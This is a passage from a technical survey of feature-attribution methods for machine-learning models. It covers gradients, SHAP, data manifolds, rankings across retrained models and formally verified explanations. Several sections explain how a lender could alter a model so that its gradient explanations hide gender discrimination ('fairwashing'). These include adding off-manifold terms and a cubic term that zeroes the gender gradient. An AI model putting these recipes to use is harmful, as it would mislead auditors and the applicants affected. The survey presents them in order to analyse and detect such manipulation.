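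Their Theorem 3 covers any utility that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, except in trivial cases where nobody can gain enough or everybody already has. It also requires the permitted inputs to include a line segment longer than δ. For every such utility, some continuous model has no continuous score that is recourse sensitive.

The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose the reach is δ = 1 and the required gain is τ = 0.5. Moving right by 1 raises f by 2x + 1, which is at least 0.5 when x ≥ −0.25. For smaller x, shorter moves to the right also fall short. By symmetry, moving left works when x ≤ 0.25, so either direction works on [−0.25, 0.25].

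The score must be negative to the left of the overlap and positive to the right of it, so a continuous score must be zero somewhere in the overlap. But everyone in the overlap has a way to gain enough, and a score of zero doesn't identify one.

The gradient, 2x, is continuous and fails only at x = 0. SmoothGrad gives the same score for this function, so it fails there too. A score of −1 for negative x and +1 otherwise always points to a sufficient gain, but it gives people at −0.01 and 0.01 opposite advice, although both pieces of advice are correct. At x = 0, recourse requires less than the strong version of sign faithfulness, which no score can satisfy there.

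Theorem 3 guarantees only one failure, though a method may have many more. Fokkema and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients, with a reference of 0, to e^(−x²) for a person who wants to lower the output. The score is negative for every nonzero x, so it always points left. But anyone at x > δ can lower the output only by moving right. This large-scale failure comes from reading a contribution score as a direction and is unrelated to continuity.

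Their more concrete example came from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A made-up checker accepts a photograph if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero for every pixel, even though darkening either one would help. On one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps, which gave the user no usable advice.

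How often the conflict arises depends partly on how far people can move. If the reach in the parabola example falls to 0.5 while the required gain stays at 0.5, moving right works only for people who start at 0.25 or above, and moving left only for those who start at −0.25 or below. People between these points can't gain enough in either direction, so the score may pass through zero there, and the gradient satisfies both requirements everywhere.

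Fokkema and colleagues prove that the arrow from an input to the nearest accepted input is continuous and recourse sensitive if the model is continuous, the accepted inputs form a convex set, and people may change any feature. Two-class logistic regression meets the convexity condition because its accepted inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The condition fails for a classifier that rejects everything inside a circle. If a person at the centre can reach the edge, every direction works equally well, and whichever one is chosen, the arrow changes abruptly between the centre and some nearby inputs.

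When the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up continuity. They still consider the jumps a problem, however rare, because everyone close to a jump has a near neighbour who receives very different advice. They also suggest changing what the explanation describes, which in the photograph example could be contrast instead of pixels.

They also suggest, as a preliminary idea, reporting every direction that works. For the parabola with a reach of 1, people in the overlap would get "left or right" and everyone else would get one direction. This removes the arbitrary choice at 0, but the set of directions still changes abruptly, from both directions at 0.25 to only "right" at 0.251. The set therefore satisfies only the weaker half of set-valued continuity (upper hemicontinuity), under which a small move may remove an option but cannot suddenly add a very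 different one.

Reporting the size of the available gain in each direction avoids even this jump, because for any continuous model the largest gain within reach in a fixed direction varies continuously with the input. With a reach of 1, a person at 0.25 can gain 1.5 by moving right and 0.5 by moving left. At 0.251, the gain from moving left is 0.498, just short of what is required. This approach requires two numbers per feature instead of one, and they still leave out changes to several features at once.

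### Rankings across equally good models

The most recent of these results uses the word "faithful" in a different sense. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again on data with strongly correlated features. Each trained model f has a non-negative importance score φⱼ(f) for every feature, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. They call a ranking of the features

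- faithful to f if it places feature j above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f),
- stable if it is the same for all the models, and
- complete if it has no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores that add up.)

Suppose two features, j and k, are correlated, and one model scores j higher while another scores k higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j, and a stable ranking puts j first for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the model that scores k higher. This argument is the whole proof, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

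If two features are symmetric in the data, swapping them inside any model produces an equally accurate model with their scores exchanged. Real features are rarely exactly symmetric, but they can come close. In data on breast tumours, for example, the worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 gradient-boosted tree models, the order of the two features' SHAP scores differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between models.

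Neural networks were less stable. Among 20 small networks trained on the tumour data, 87 per cent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. To check for sampling error in SHAP, one fixed network was explained 20 times with different background samples, and only 11 per cent of pairs changed order that often.

Their method, DASH, avoids this conflict by averaging the scores of many retrained models and accepting ties between features that the data do not distinguish. The order of perimeter and area still changed in 29.8 per cent of comparisons when each average covered 25 models. They report a rate of zero for averages of 50 models, but they had only 50 models in total. If they drew the models without replacement, every average was the same and the order could not have changed. By their own formula, it would take about 120 models to reduce the rate for this pair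 to 5 per cent.

None of this limits what one can say about a single fixed classifier. It has only one set of exact scores, and ranking the features by those scores is faithful and complete as Caraker and colleagues define those terms. They note that their theorem describes the set of good models, not one deployed model. The problem arises when someone retrains the model or compares it with another.

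Their sense of "faithful" also requires only that a ranking agree with the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model. A rule that gives blood pressure a 1 and glucose a 0 for every model produces a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. The ranking is the same for every model, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the scores contain no information about any of the models. Conversely, two models can have different rankings that are both accurate. In the invented credit example, where income and a feature of the applicant's area have a correlation of 0.95, one model might use only income and another only area. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each describes its own model exactly.

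(Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and the theorem is about what such methods fail to reveal.)

Averaging can therefore make an explanation less faithful to the model that made the decision. In a lending simulation with 25 models, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on the model. They recommend that lenders report correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, jointly as the main risk factors. This fairly summarizes what the data support, but if the lender's model uses only income, its rejection notices would name a factor that had no effect on the decision.

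## Which changes to the input should count

Two models can give the same output for every input that occurs and still have different gradients. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ give the same output for every applicant, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). All three gradients are faithful by Definition 4, which also covers changes to x₁ with x₂ held fixed, and such changes do affect the three outputs differently. But no applicant's data change that way, so it is debatable whether an explanation should describe those effects.

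### Tangent directions

Researchers often assume that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a set that looks flat up close and has fewer dimensions than the data have features. A direction is tangent to the manifold at x if a path can leave x in that direction while staying on the manifold. A direction is normal if it is at right angles to every tangent direction. Here the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂, so (1, 1) is tangent and (1, −1) is normal.

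Every gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and projection keeps only the tangent part. For this line, it replaces both entries with their average, so all three gradients become (0.5, 0.5).

The same happens for any two models that agree on the manifold, because their outputs change at the same rate along any path within it. If g and g′ are their gradients at a point on the path and v is the path's direction there, then v·g = v·g′. This holds for every tangent v, so the parts of g and g′ tangent to the manifold are equal.

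However, the projected scores are unfaithful by the definitions of Potyka and colleagues. For 10x₁ − 9x₂, the projected score of x₂ is 0.5, although raising x₂ alone lowers the output. If Definition 4 were weakened to cover only changes along the manifold, the projected gradient would satisfy it, but so would any other scores with the same tangent part. In this example, those are all the pairs that add up to 1, and the projected gradient is the shortest of them.

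Which pair is shortest depends on the units. Suppose the second record uses a smaller currency unit, so its values are ten times larger. The tangent direction becomes (1, 10), and the projected gradient of the model x₁ becomes (0.0099, 0.099). Converted back to the original unit, the scores are 0.01 for x₁ and 0.99 for x₂. The model's output still doesn't depend on x₂, yet x₂ now has almost all of the total score. The plain gradient is still (1, 0) after the same conversion.

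### Altering gradients while keeping the predictions

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed how a bank could exploit this freedom to make a biased model look fair. Their hypothetical bank uses logistic regression, with weights of 0.9 for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 for income. It then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple of it to the logit without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times this expression changes the logit's gradient from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible.

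On a curved manifold, a manipulator can add a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but slopes in the normal directions. Anders and colleagues prove that such functions exist. If the manifold has d dimensions and the inputs have D, the manipulator can control the gradient in D − d directions at every data point, but can't change its tangent component. For example, when income is recorded twice, the two scores must add up to 1, so they can't both be negative.

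They also altered neural networks by training a second network to match an ordinary image classifier's outputs while producing explanations that formed the number 42. They did this for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On test images, the structural similarity between the explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. A single altered network produced manipulated explanations under three methods: the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes a similar argument about the manifolds formed by a network's internal activations.

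Anders and colleagues propose projection as the remedy. In the bank example, it gives both models the scores (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again has by far the largest score. For digits and clothing, they estimated the tangent directions by fitting a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Small changes to those numbers change the image in roughly tangent directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations of the original and altered networks looked similar, and networks trained specifically to manipulate the projected explanations were much less successful.

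### Adding the same function to every logit

As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, logit gradients can change even when the probabilities stay the same for every possible input, realistic or not. The softmax function converts the logits z_r into probabilities:

C_y = e^(z_y) / Σ_r e^(z_r).

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by e^(q(x)), so C_y does not change. But every logit's gradient changes by the gradient of q, which can be anything.

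For example, we can write the heart-disease model with two logits, −11 + 0.05x₁ + 0.6x₂ for disease and 0 for no disease. Subtracting 0.05x₁ from both gives −11 + 0.6x₂ and −0.05x₁. Our patient's risk is still 0.401, but the disease logit no longer depends on blood pressure.

The gradient of a probability cannot change in this way. By the formula given earlier for three or more classes, it depends on the logits' slopes only through the difference between the class's own slope and the probability-weighted average slope of all the classes. Adding the same amount to every slope changes both equally, because the probabilities sum to 1, and so leaves the difference unchanged. The difference between two logits is unaffected for the same reason, as is the single logit of a two-class model.

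Using probabilities instead of logits does not prevent the bank's trick, however. Adding q to every logit leaves the function C unchanged, so its gradient is unchanged too. The bank alters C, though only away from the data. The gradient of the altered probability is C(1 − C) times (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which is as misleading as the logit's gradient.

Anders and colleagues note that explanations usually use logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports an alteration of this kind to VGG19, a standard image network. Afterward, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities were unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanations.

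### SHAP on a diagonal

Interventional SHAP combines one person's values with other people's, so it too can depend on inputs that never occur. Proposition 6.1 of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* gives an extreme case. The data are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, so x₁ = x₂. The model is constant on each cell of a grid, with outputs between −1 and 1 that average zero over the data. SHAP's scores for one input then give no information about the model's outputs on other real inputs.

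The SHAP formula shows why. Let f be the output at the explained input, v₁ the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ comes from the population, and v₂ the average output when the roles are reversed. Then

SHAP₁ = (f + v₁ − v₂)/2 and SHAP₂ = (f − v₁ + v₂)/2.

The two scores add up to f, which the reader already knows. Their difference is v₁ − v₂, which compares a column of the grid with a row. The column and row share one cell, which is the only diagonal cell in either, and it cancels in the subtraction. The difference therefore depends only on cells that contain no data.

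Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are either both low or both high in every real input. The model outputs 0.4 when both are low and −0.4 when both are high. If it outputs 1 when only x₁ is low and −1 when only x₂ is low, then for an input where both are low, the SHAP scores are 0.7 for x₁ and −0.3 for x₂. Swapping the outputs 1 and −1 swaps these scores, even though the model's output for every real input stays the same.

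The same proposition shows that SHAP is informative for grid functions when the data fill the whole square. Conditional SHAP never uses the empty cells, but it is no more helpful when the data lie on the diagonal. Each feature then determines the other, so v₁ and v₂ both equal f, and each feature gets a score of f/2 for every model.

### Do tangent gradients explain better?

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that attributions are more "structured and explanatory" the better they align with the tangent directions of the data manifold. The paper measures alignment by dividing the length of the attribution's tangent component by the length of the whole attribution. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input has d, a random vector scores about √(k/d).

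They trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to produce a new dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. The manifold has 10 dimensions, and each image has 1,024 pixels. A random vector scores about 0.1 on this dataset. The gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.31, so only about a tenth of its squared length was tangent to the manifold, and gradient × input scored 0.40. On all six of their datasets, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were better aligned with the manifold than the plain gradient.

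Participants then compared pairs of these pictures without being told what the pictures were. In 600 comparisons, they chose the tangent part of an attribution as more structured 580 times and never chose the normal part. Given two attributions for the same digit, they preferred the better aligned one by 315 to 143. On CIFAR-10, they voted 217 to 36 that gradient × input highlighted the object better than the gradient did.

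These are judgements of plausibility. Bordt and colleagues accept that alignment is not enough, because a random tangent vector also looks structured but has nothing to do with the model. But they consider alignment necessary, and would not call an unaligned attribution an explanation even if it were "highly salient to the model". This requirement conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

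Better results on tests that remove pixels do not settle the matter either. On the generated digits, Bordt and colleagues ranked pixels using only the tangent directions, not the classifier, and this ranking beat every explanation method on a test that removes pixels and retrains the network. On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network so that its logits also modelled the distribution of the images. Its gradients were better than a standard network's own gradients at finding pixels that the standard network could do without. Another model's gradients can hardly describe the standard network more faithfully than its own do, so good scores on such tests probably reflect knowledge of the images.

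High accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradient aligns with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem on which a network makes no errors, yet its gradient is tangent to the manifold for almost half of the inputs and normal to it for almost half. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, improved alignment on every dataset they tried, raising it from 0.31 to 0.68 on the generated digits.

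Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect alignment with robustness to noise in the normal directions. Small noise u changes the output by about g·u, where g is the gradient. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². Keeping only the normal part of the noise reduces this to σ²‖gₙ‖², where gₙ is the normal part of g. The ratio ‖gₙ‖²/‖g‖² therefore measures both the model's relative sensitivity to normal noise and the gradient's misalignment. The ratio is 0.997 for the model 10x₁ − 9x₂ and 0.5 for x₁.

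Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of regularisation, at various strengths and with ten random seeds. With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise. Stronger regularisation reduced the sensitivity to normal noise while leaving the sensitivity to tangent noise roughly constant. Beyond some point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate strengths, the gradients looked most like the changes by which a generative model would make an image more typical of its class. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect. But if a model is insensitive to normal changes, its plain and projected gradients are nearly the same, so it matters less which one people report.

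### Estimating the tangent directions

Newer generative models offer other ways to estimate the tangent directions. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, as the noise level approaches zero, a perfectly trained model moves any input near the manifold to the closest point on it. The derivatives of this step give the projection onto the tangent directions. When the income is recorded twice, the step replaces both values with their average, so every entry in its matrix of derivatives is 0.5. Multiplying this matrix by (10, −9) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is the correct projection.

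*GeoEdit* (2026) avoids computing these derivatives. It makes slightly perturbed copies of the noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, generates an image from each copy, and takes the main directions in which the results differ. Both methods were designed for optimisation and image editing, not explanation, and both depend on how well the generative model has learned the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this the drawback of keeping to the manifold, since the additional model needs validation too.

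Small estimation errors can matter a lot if someone has altered the classifier. If an auditor of the bank estimates the tax rate as 0.401 instead of 0.4, the altered model's projected income score is −0.78 instead of 0.09, because a small fraction of its very large normal part now counts as tangent.

Other researchers use generative models to keep the path of Integrated Gradients among realistic images. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) does this with a learned flow from noise to data, but does not prove that the path stays on the manifold. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether such paths help. When they straightened the generated paths but kept the end points, the attributions were as good or better. Straight lines from random noise, without a generative model, matched or beat the generated paths on three datasets and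 two classifiers. Averaging over several noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. However, some of these measures delete or insert pixels, so they also run the classifier on unrealistic images. They can show that the generated paths add little to those scores, but not whether realism matters.

### Auditing a lender

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice depends on the question. For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend explaining the model with interventional SHAP. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. They had to fall further,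 because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP score. The test also changes one feature while holding the rest fixed, so using it already assumes that such changes count.

A better argument for describing the whole function is that conditions can change. Suppose the government in the bank example cuts the tax rate from 40 to 39 per cent. For an applicant with an income of 1 in the model's units, the altered model's logit rises by 10, enough to lift the probability of approval from 1 per cent to 99.5 per cent. The original model's logit doesn't change. An auditor who saw only projected scores would have no warning of this, because the two models have identical projected scores. The auditor also couldn't tell from those scores whether a lender uses income or a protected characteristic if the two always vary together.

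The argument for considering only realistic changes is that a model's training data do not determine how it responds to unrealistic ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls that response "extrapolation, not interpretation". An auditor who looked at the altered model's full gradient would see scores of 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and might overlook the 0.9 for gender, even though gender matters far more for real applicants.

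Describing the whole function can also miss discrimination through proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. They suggest using conditional scores to detect when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that a lender has excluded. But any feature correlated with the model's inputs can receive such credit, so the credit is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over whether to credit such features the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. *Statistical and Structural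 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) continues the debate by comparing the two kinds of score on four prediction tasks using US census data.

An auditor could reasonably ask for the tangent and normal parts of the gradient separately. The tangent part describes how the output varies among similar real applicants. A large normal part is a warning that the model responds strongly to combinations of features absent from its training data.

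Even both parts together can miss discrimination by gender, because gender in the bank's model is either 1 or −1. Anders and colleagues treat the data as a plane on which gender varies continuously, but real applicants lie on two separate lines, one for each gender. No tangent direction changes gender, so a strict projection would give gender a score of zero for every model. The bank could make the plain gradient zero as well by replacing the term 0.9x in the logit, where x is gender, with 0.9x − 0.45(x³ − x). The two expressions are equal at 1 and −1, but the second has a slope of zero at both. Men's logits would still be 1.8 higher than those of women with the same finances, which the auditor could discover by switching an applicant's gender and rerunning the model.

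## Explanations proved to hold over a region

Rerunning the bank's model with gender switched covers both values of that feature, but a continuous feature has infinitely many values, so reruns can't cover them all. Program verification methods can instead prove a statement about every input in a region at once. For classifiers, the statement is usually that some of the input's features are enough to determine the predicted class.

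### Sufficient feature sets

Let x be an input with predicted class c, and let D be a domain of allowed inputs, such as a box that gives each feature a range. A set S of features is sufficient if the classifier assigns class c to every input in D that agrees with x on S. Many researchers call a sufficient set an abductive explanation. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient.

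Suppose the logit is f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, both features lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts the positive class when f > 0. At (0.8, 0.5), f is 1.9. If x₁ stays at 0.8 and x₂ varies, then f = 1.4 + x₂, which is always positive, so {x₁} is sufficient. If x₂ stays at 0.5 and x₁ varies, then f = 3x₁ − 0.5, which is negative when x₁ is below 1/6, so {x₂} is not sufficient.

Sufficient sets can explain confident predictions, for which gradient scores are close to zero. In the heart-disease model, the patient with a pressure of 200 and a glucose of 10 has a risk of 0.993. Suppose the model calls patients high-risk when their logit is positive, and the domain allows pressures from 90 to 220 mmHg and glucose from 3 to 15 mmol/L. With the pressure fixed at 200, the logit is at least 0.8, so the pressure alone is sufficient. Glucose alone is not, because a pressure of 90 with a glucose of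 10 would give a logit of −0.5.

The result depends on the domain. If glucose could fall to 1, the logit at a pressure of 200 would be −0.4, and pressure alone would no longer be sufficient. Explanations can also become uninformative near the threshold. For the patient with a pressure of 140 and a glucose of 6, only the two features together are sufficient, so the explanation is the whole record.

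*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a smaller domain, in which each feature moves by at most a chosen distance ε. For f at (0.8, 0.5), with both features also kept between 0 and 1, the minimal sufficient sets are as follows.

| ε | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Below 0.475 | The empty set |
| From 0.475 to just below 0.633 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.633 or more | {x₁} |

The empty set means that no change of this size can alter the class. Wu and colleagues say that there is then no valid explanation, and that getting one requires a larger ε. They also extend the definition to regression, where the output must stay within a chosen distance δ of its original value.

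### From a slice to a region

The guarantee for {x₁} covers only inputs where x₁ is exactly 0.8. These inputs form a line, which has no area, so if x₁ varies continuously in the population, the guarantee applies to almost no one else. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) make this objection to sufficient feature sets in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. The objection is weaker for a feature such as the number of missed payments, which is zero for many applicants.

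A sufficient feature set doesn't include how far x₁ can move without changing the class. In this example f is positive whenever x₁ > 1/3, which covers two thirds of the square. Such a wider region usually exists. If the classifier is continuous and the domain is closed and bounded, the lead of class c over the other classes has a smallest value m on the line. Suppose m is positive and the lead changes by at most L per unit of x₁. Then x₁ can move by any distance less than m/L without changing the class. Here m is 1.4 and L is 3, so x₁ can fall by almost 0.467, to just above 1/3.

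*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, defines an interval explanation as a set of ranges for some of the features that together guarantee the class. Programs that compute one usually start from the input or from a sufficient set and widen one range at a time, checking at each step that the guarantee still holds.

The order of widening affects the result. If we start at (0.8, 0.5) and widen x₂ first, it can take any value from 0 to 1, and x₁ can then go down to 1/3. If we widen x₁ first, it can go down to 1/6, but x₂ can then only range from 0.5 to 1, so the box covers 5/12 of the square. The positive class fills five sixths of the square, but no box inside it can cover more than two thirds, because the class boundary is slanted and a box's sides are parallel to the axes.

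### Regions taken from a proof

Labbaf and colleagues allow regions of any shape. Their space explanation is a formula in the features that guarantees class c wherever it is true. Both x₁ > 1/3 and 3x₁ + x₂ > 1 are space explanations for f. To find such formulas, they use a solver, a program that decides whether a list of constraints has a solution:

1. List A fixes the input: x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5.
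2. List B describes the network and the domain, and adds that the class is not c. For f, it contains the ranges of the features and 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.
3. The solver proves that no input satisfies both lists. This must be true, because the input in A has class c.
4. From the proof, the solver extracts a formula called a Craig interpolant. It follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that occur in both lists, which are the input features.

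Because the interpolant follows from A, its region contains the original input. Because it contradicts B, the region contains no input of another class.

For linear constraints, the extraction can use Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.9. In the example, adding three times x₁ ≥ 0.8 to x₂ ≥ 0.5, both from A's constraints, gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.9, while B requires 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The inequality derived from A is one interpolant, and it covers 20 per cent of the square. The negation of B's inequality, 3x₁ + x₂ > 1, is another, and it covers 83 per cent, which is the whole positive class. Any threshold between 1 and 2.9 also works.

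The same contradiction can have several proofs. Adding x₂ ≥ 0 to B's main inequality gives 3x₁ ≤ 1, which contradicts x₁ ≥ 0.8 without using the value of x₂. Negating 3x₁ ≤ 1 gives the interpolant x₁ > 1/3, which no longer contains x₂. Labbaf and colleagues argue that the relationships between features in their explanations are meaningful because they come from a mathematical proof. The relationships are certainly correct, but which ones appear depends partly on which proof the solver finds.

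In a ReLU network, the solver also has to handle each ReLU being on or off. Each combination of on and off states gives a linear problem, and a further procedure joins the results with "and" and "or" into an explanation made of many linear inequalities.

An explanation can be shortened by finding an unsatisfiable core, which is a part of list A that still contradicts B. In the example, x₁ = 0.8 contradicts B by itself, so we can drop x₂ = 0.5. When A contains the input's own constraints and nothing more can be dropped from the core, the features that remain are a minimal sufficient set. We can also drop inequalities from an interpolant as long as the rest still contradict B, and the region then grows or stays the same.

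Labbaf and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on a network that has one hidden layer of 50 neurons and predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The figures are averages per patient.

| Explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
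| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolant was the fastest to compute and the hardest to read. Reducing it as far as possible left 6.4 inequalities but took 8 seconds. For a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an interpolant took about 10 seconds and had 209 inequalities. Reducing the explanations of 50 digits did not finish within two hours.

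In the second column of the table, a feature counts as not fixed even if it can move only slightly, so the column does not measure the size of the region. When the researchers compared the regions directly, interpolants and interval explanations typically overlapped without either containing the other. Volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions, but easy to compute for the small three-feature network that Kolárik and colleagues use as an illustration. Their sufficient set covers a line, their interval explanation covers 19 per cent of the domain, and their space explanation, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, covers half. The whole class covers 91 per cent.

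Labbaf and colleagues also interpolate two features at a time, such as age and blood pressure, to make explanations easier to read. The resulting regions are clear when plotted and closely follow even curved decision boundaries. However, the other 11 features stay fixed at the patient's values, so these regions again have no volume in the full space.

### Checking a set with a network verifier

VeriX finds sufficient sets with a verifier, a program that checks whether a network's predicted class stays the same throughout a region. It starts with every feature fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. At each step, the verifier checks whether the class can change when that feature and those already released each move by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature stays released. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX fixes the feature again and keeps the counterexample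 to show how the class could change.

The resulting set is minimal, because releasing any of its features already failed when fewer other features were free. It may not be the smallest possible set, and it depends on the order in which features are released. For f with ε = 0.5, releasing x₁ first gives {x₂}, and releasing x₂ first gives {x₁}. VeriX ranks the features by sensitivity to choose an order that tends to produce small sets.

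To prove that the class cannot change, a verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain each logit, or each difference between two logits. If the ranges show that the logit of class c stays above all the others, the proof is complete. If they are too wide to show this, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off, and tries again. The number of cases can double with every split, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

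Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, ran VeriX on 100 images from each of two datasets. For a fully connected network on MNIST digits, it took an average of 700 seconds per image and fixed 472 of the 784 pixels. For a convolutional network on traffic signs, it took 1,536 seconds and fixed 765 features. A later version, VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), fixes fewer features and takes less time.

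VeriX needs one verifier call per feature, whereas interpolation needs one call in total. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply and interpolation's changed little. Adding layers slowed interpolation more than VeriX, probably because the interpolation solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

For large networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. A program that fixes every feature on which the verifier times out still gives a sufficient set, but the set can be far too large. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show an example in which such a set covers much of the image of a digit, for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. They say that minimal sets are difficult to compute for networks with more than tens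 of ReLUs, unless there are few inputs.

They instead sort features into three groups: those the verifier proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. The unknown features can still vary in later steps, so the search for counterexamples covers a larger region. For the same digit, the pixels with counterexamples form a small group that suggests how the digit could turn into another. On a small network with nine features, the older approach fixed features 6, 7 and 9, though it had a counterexample only for 6. The new approach found counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9 and left 7 unknown. If the verifier always finishes, no features are unknown and the result is an ordinary minimal set.

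### Scores from guaranteed bounds

*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduces EVA, which uses the verifier's ranges to score groups of features. EVA first finds an upper limit on how far any other class could get ahead of class c if every feature moved within the region. If this limit is zero or less, the class cannot change. EVA then repeats the calculation with a group of features fixed and scores the group by how much the limit falls.

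For f on the whole square, the limit is 1, because f falls to −1 at (0, 0). Fixing x₁ lowers the limit to −1.4, which proves that {x₁} is sufficient, and fixing x₂ lowers it only to 0.5. The scores are 2.4 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. If each feature can instead move by ε in either direction, its score in a linear two-class model is ε times the absolute value of its gradient score. EVA then ranks features by the size of their gradient scores but loses the signs.

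A limit of zero or less is a proof, but the scores are only estimates. Each score is the difference between two limits, which in a network may be too high by different amounts, so the score can be larger or smaller than the true effect of fixing the features. The limits also depend heavily on the method used to calculate the ranges. On MNIST, the average limit was 4.58 with interval arithmetic alone and 1.55 with a combination of three methods.

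EVA is much faster than VeriX because it never splits the problem into cases. It produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds for MNIST and in 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10, though it scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels. For ImageNet, 100 explanations took 6,454 seconds, and Fel and colleagues had to give up the guarantee. They estimated the ranges inside the network from random samples, which can miss extreme values, and used guaranteed bounds only for the last layers.

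### Proofs against one alternative class

Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, saves time by considering only one alternative class. The user chooses this class, since some mistakes are more dangerous than others, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign rather than a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the features by the absolute gradient of the alternative class's logit. It then uses binary search to find the longest list from the top of the ranking whose features can all move by ε without the alternative overtaking the predicted class. This takes about 10 verifier calls for 784 pixels.

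ViTaX reports the features that may change, while VeriX reports those that must stay fixed. For f with ε = 0.5, ViTaX reports {x₁}, meaning that x₁ can move by 0.5 if x₂ stays fixed. VeriX also reports {x₁} if it lets x₂ vary first, but its {x₁} means that x₂ can move if x₁ stays fixed.

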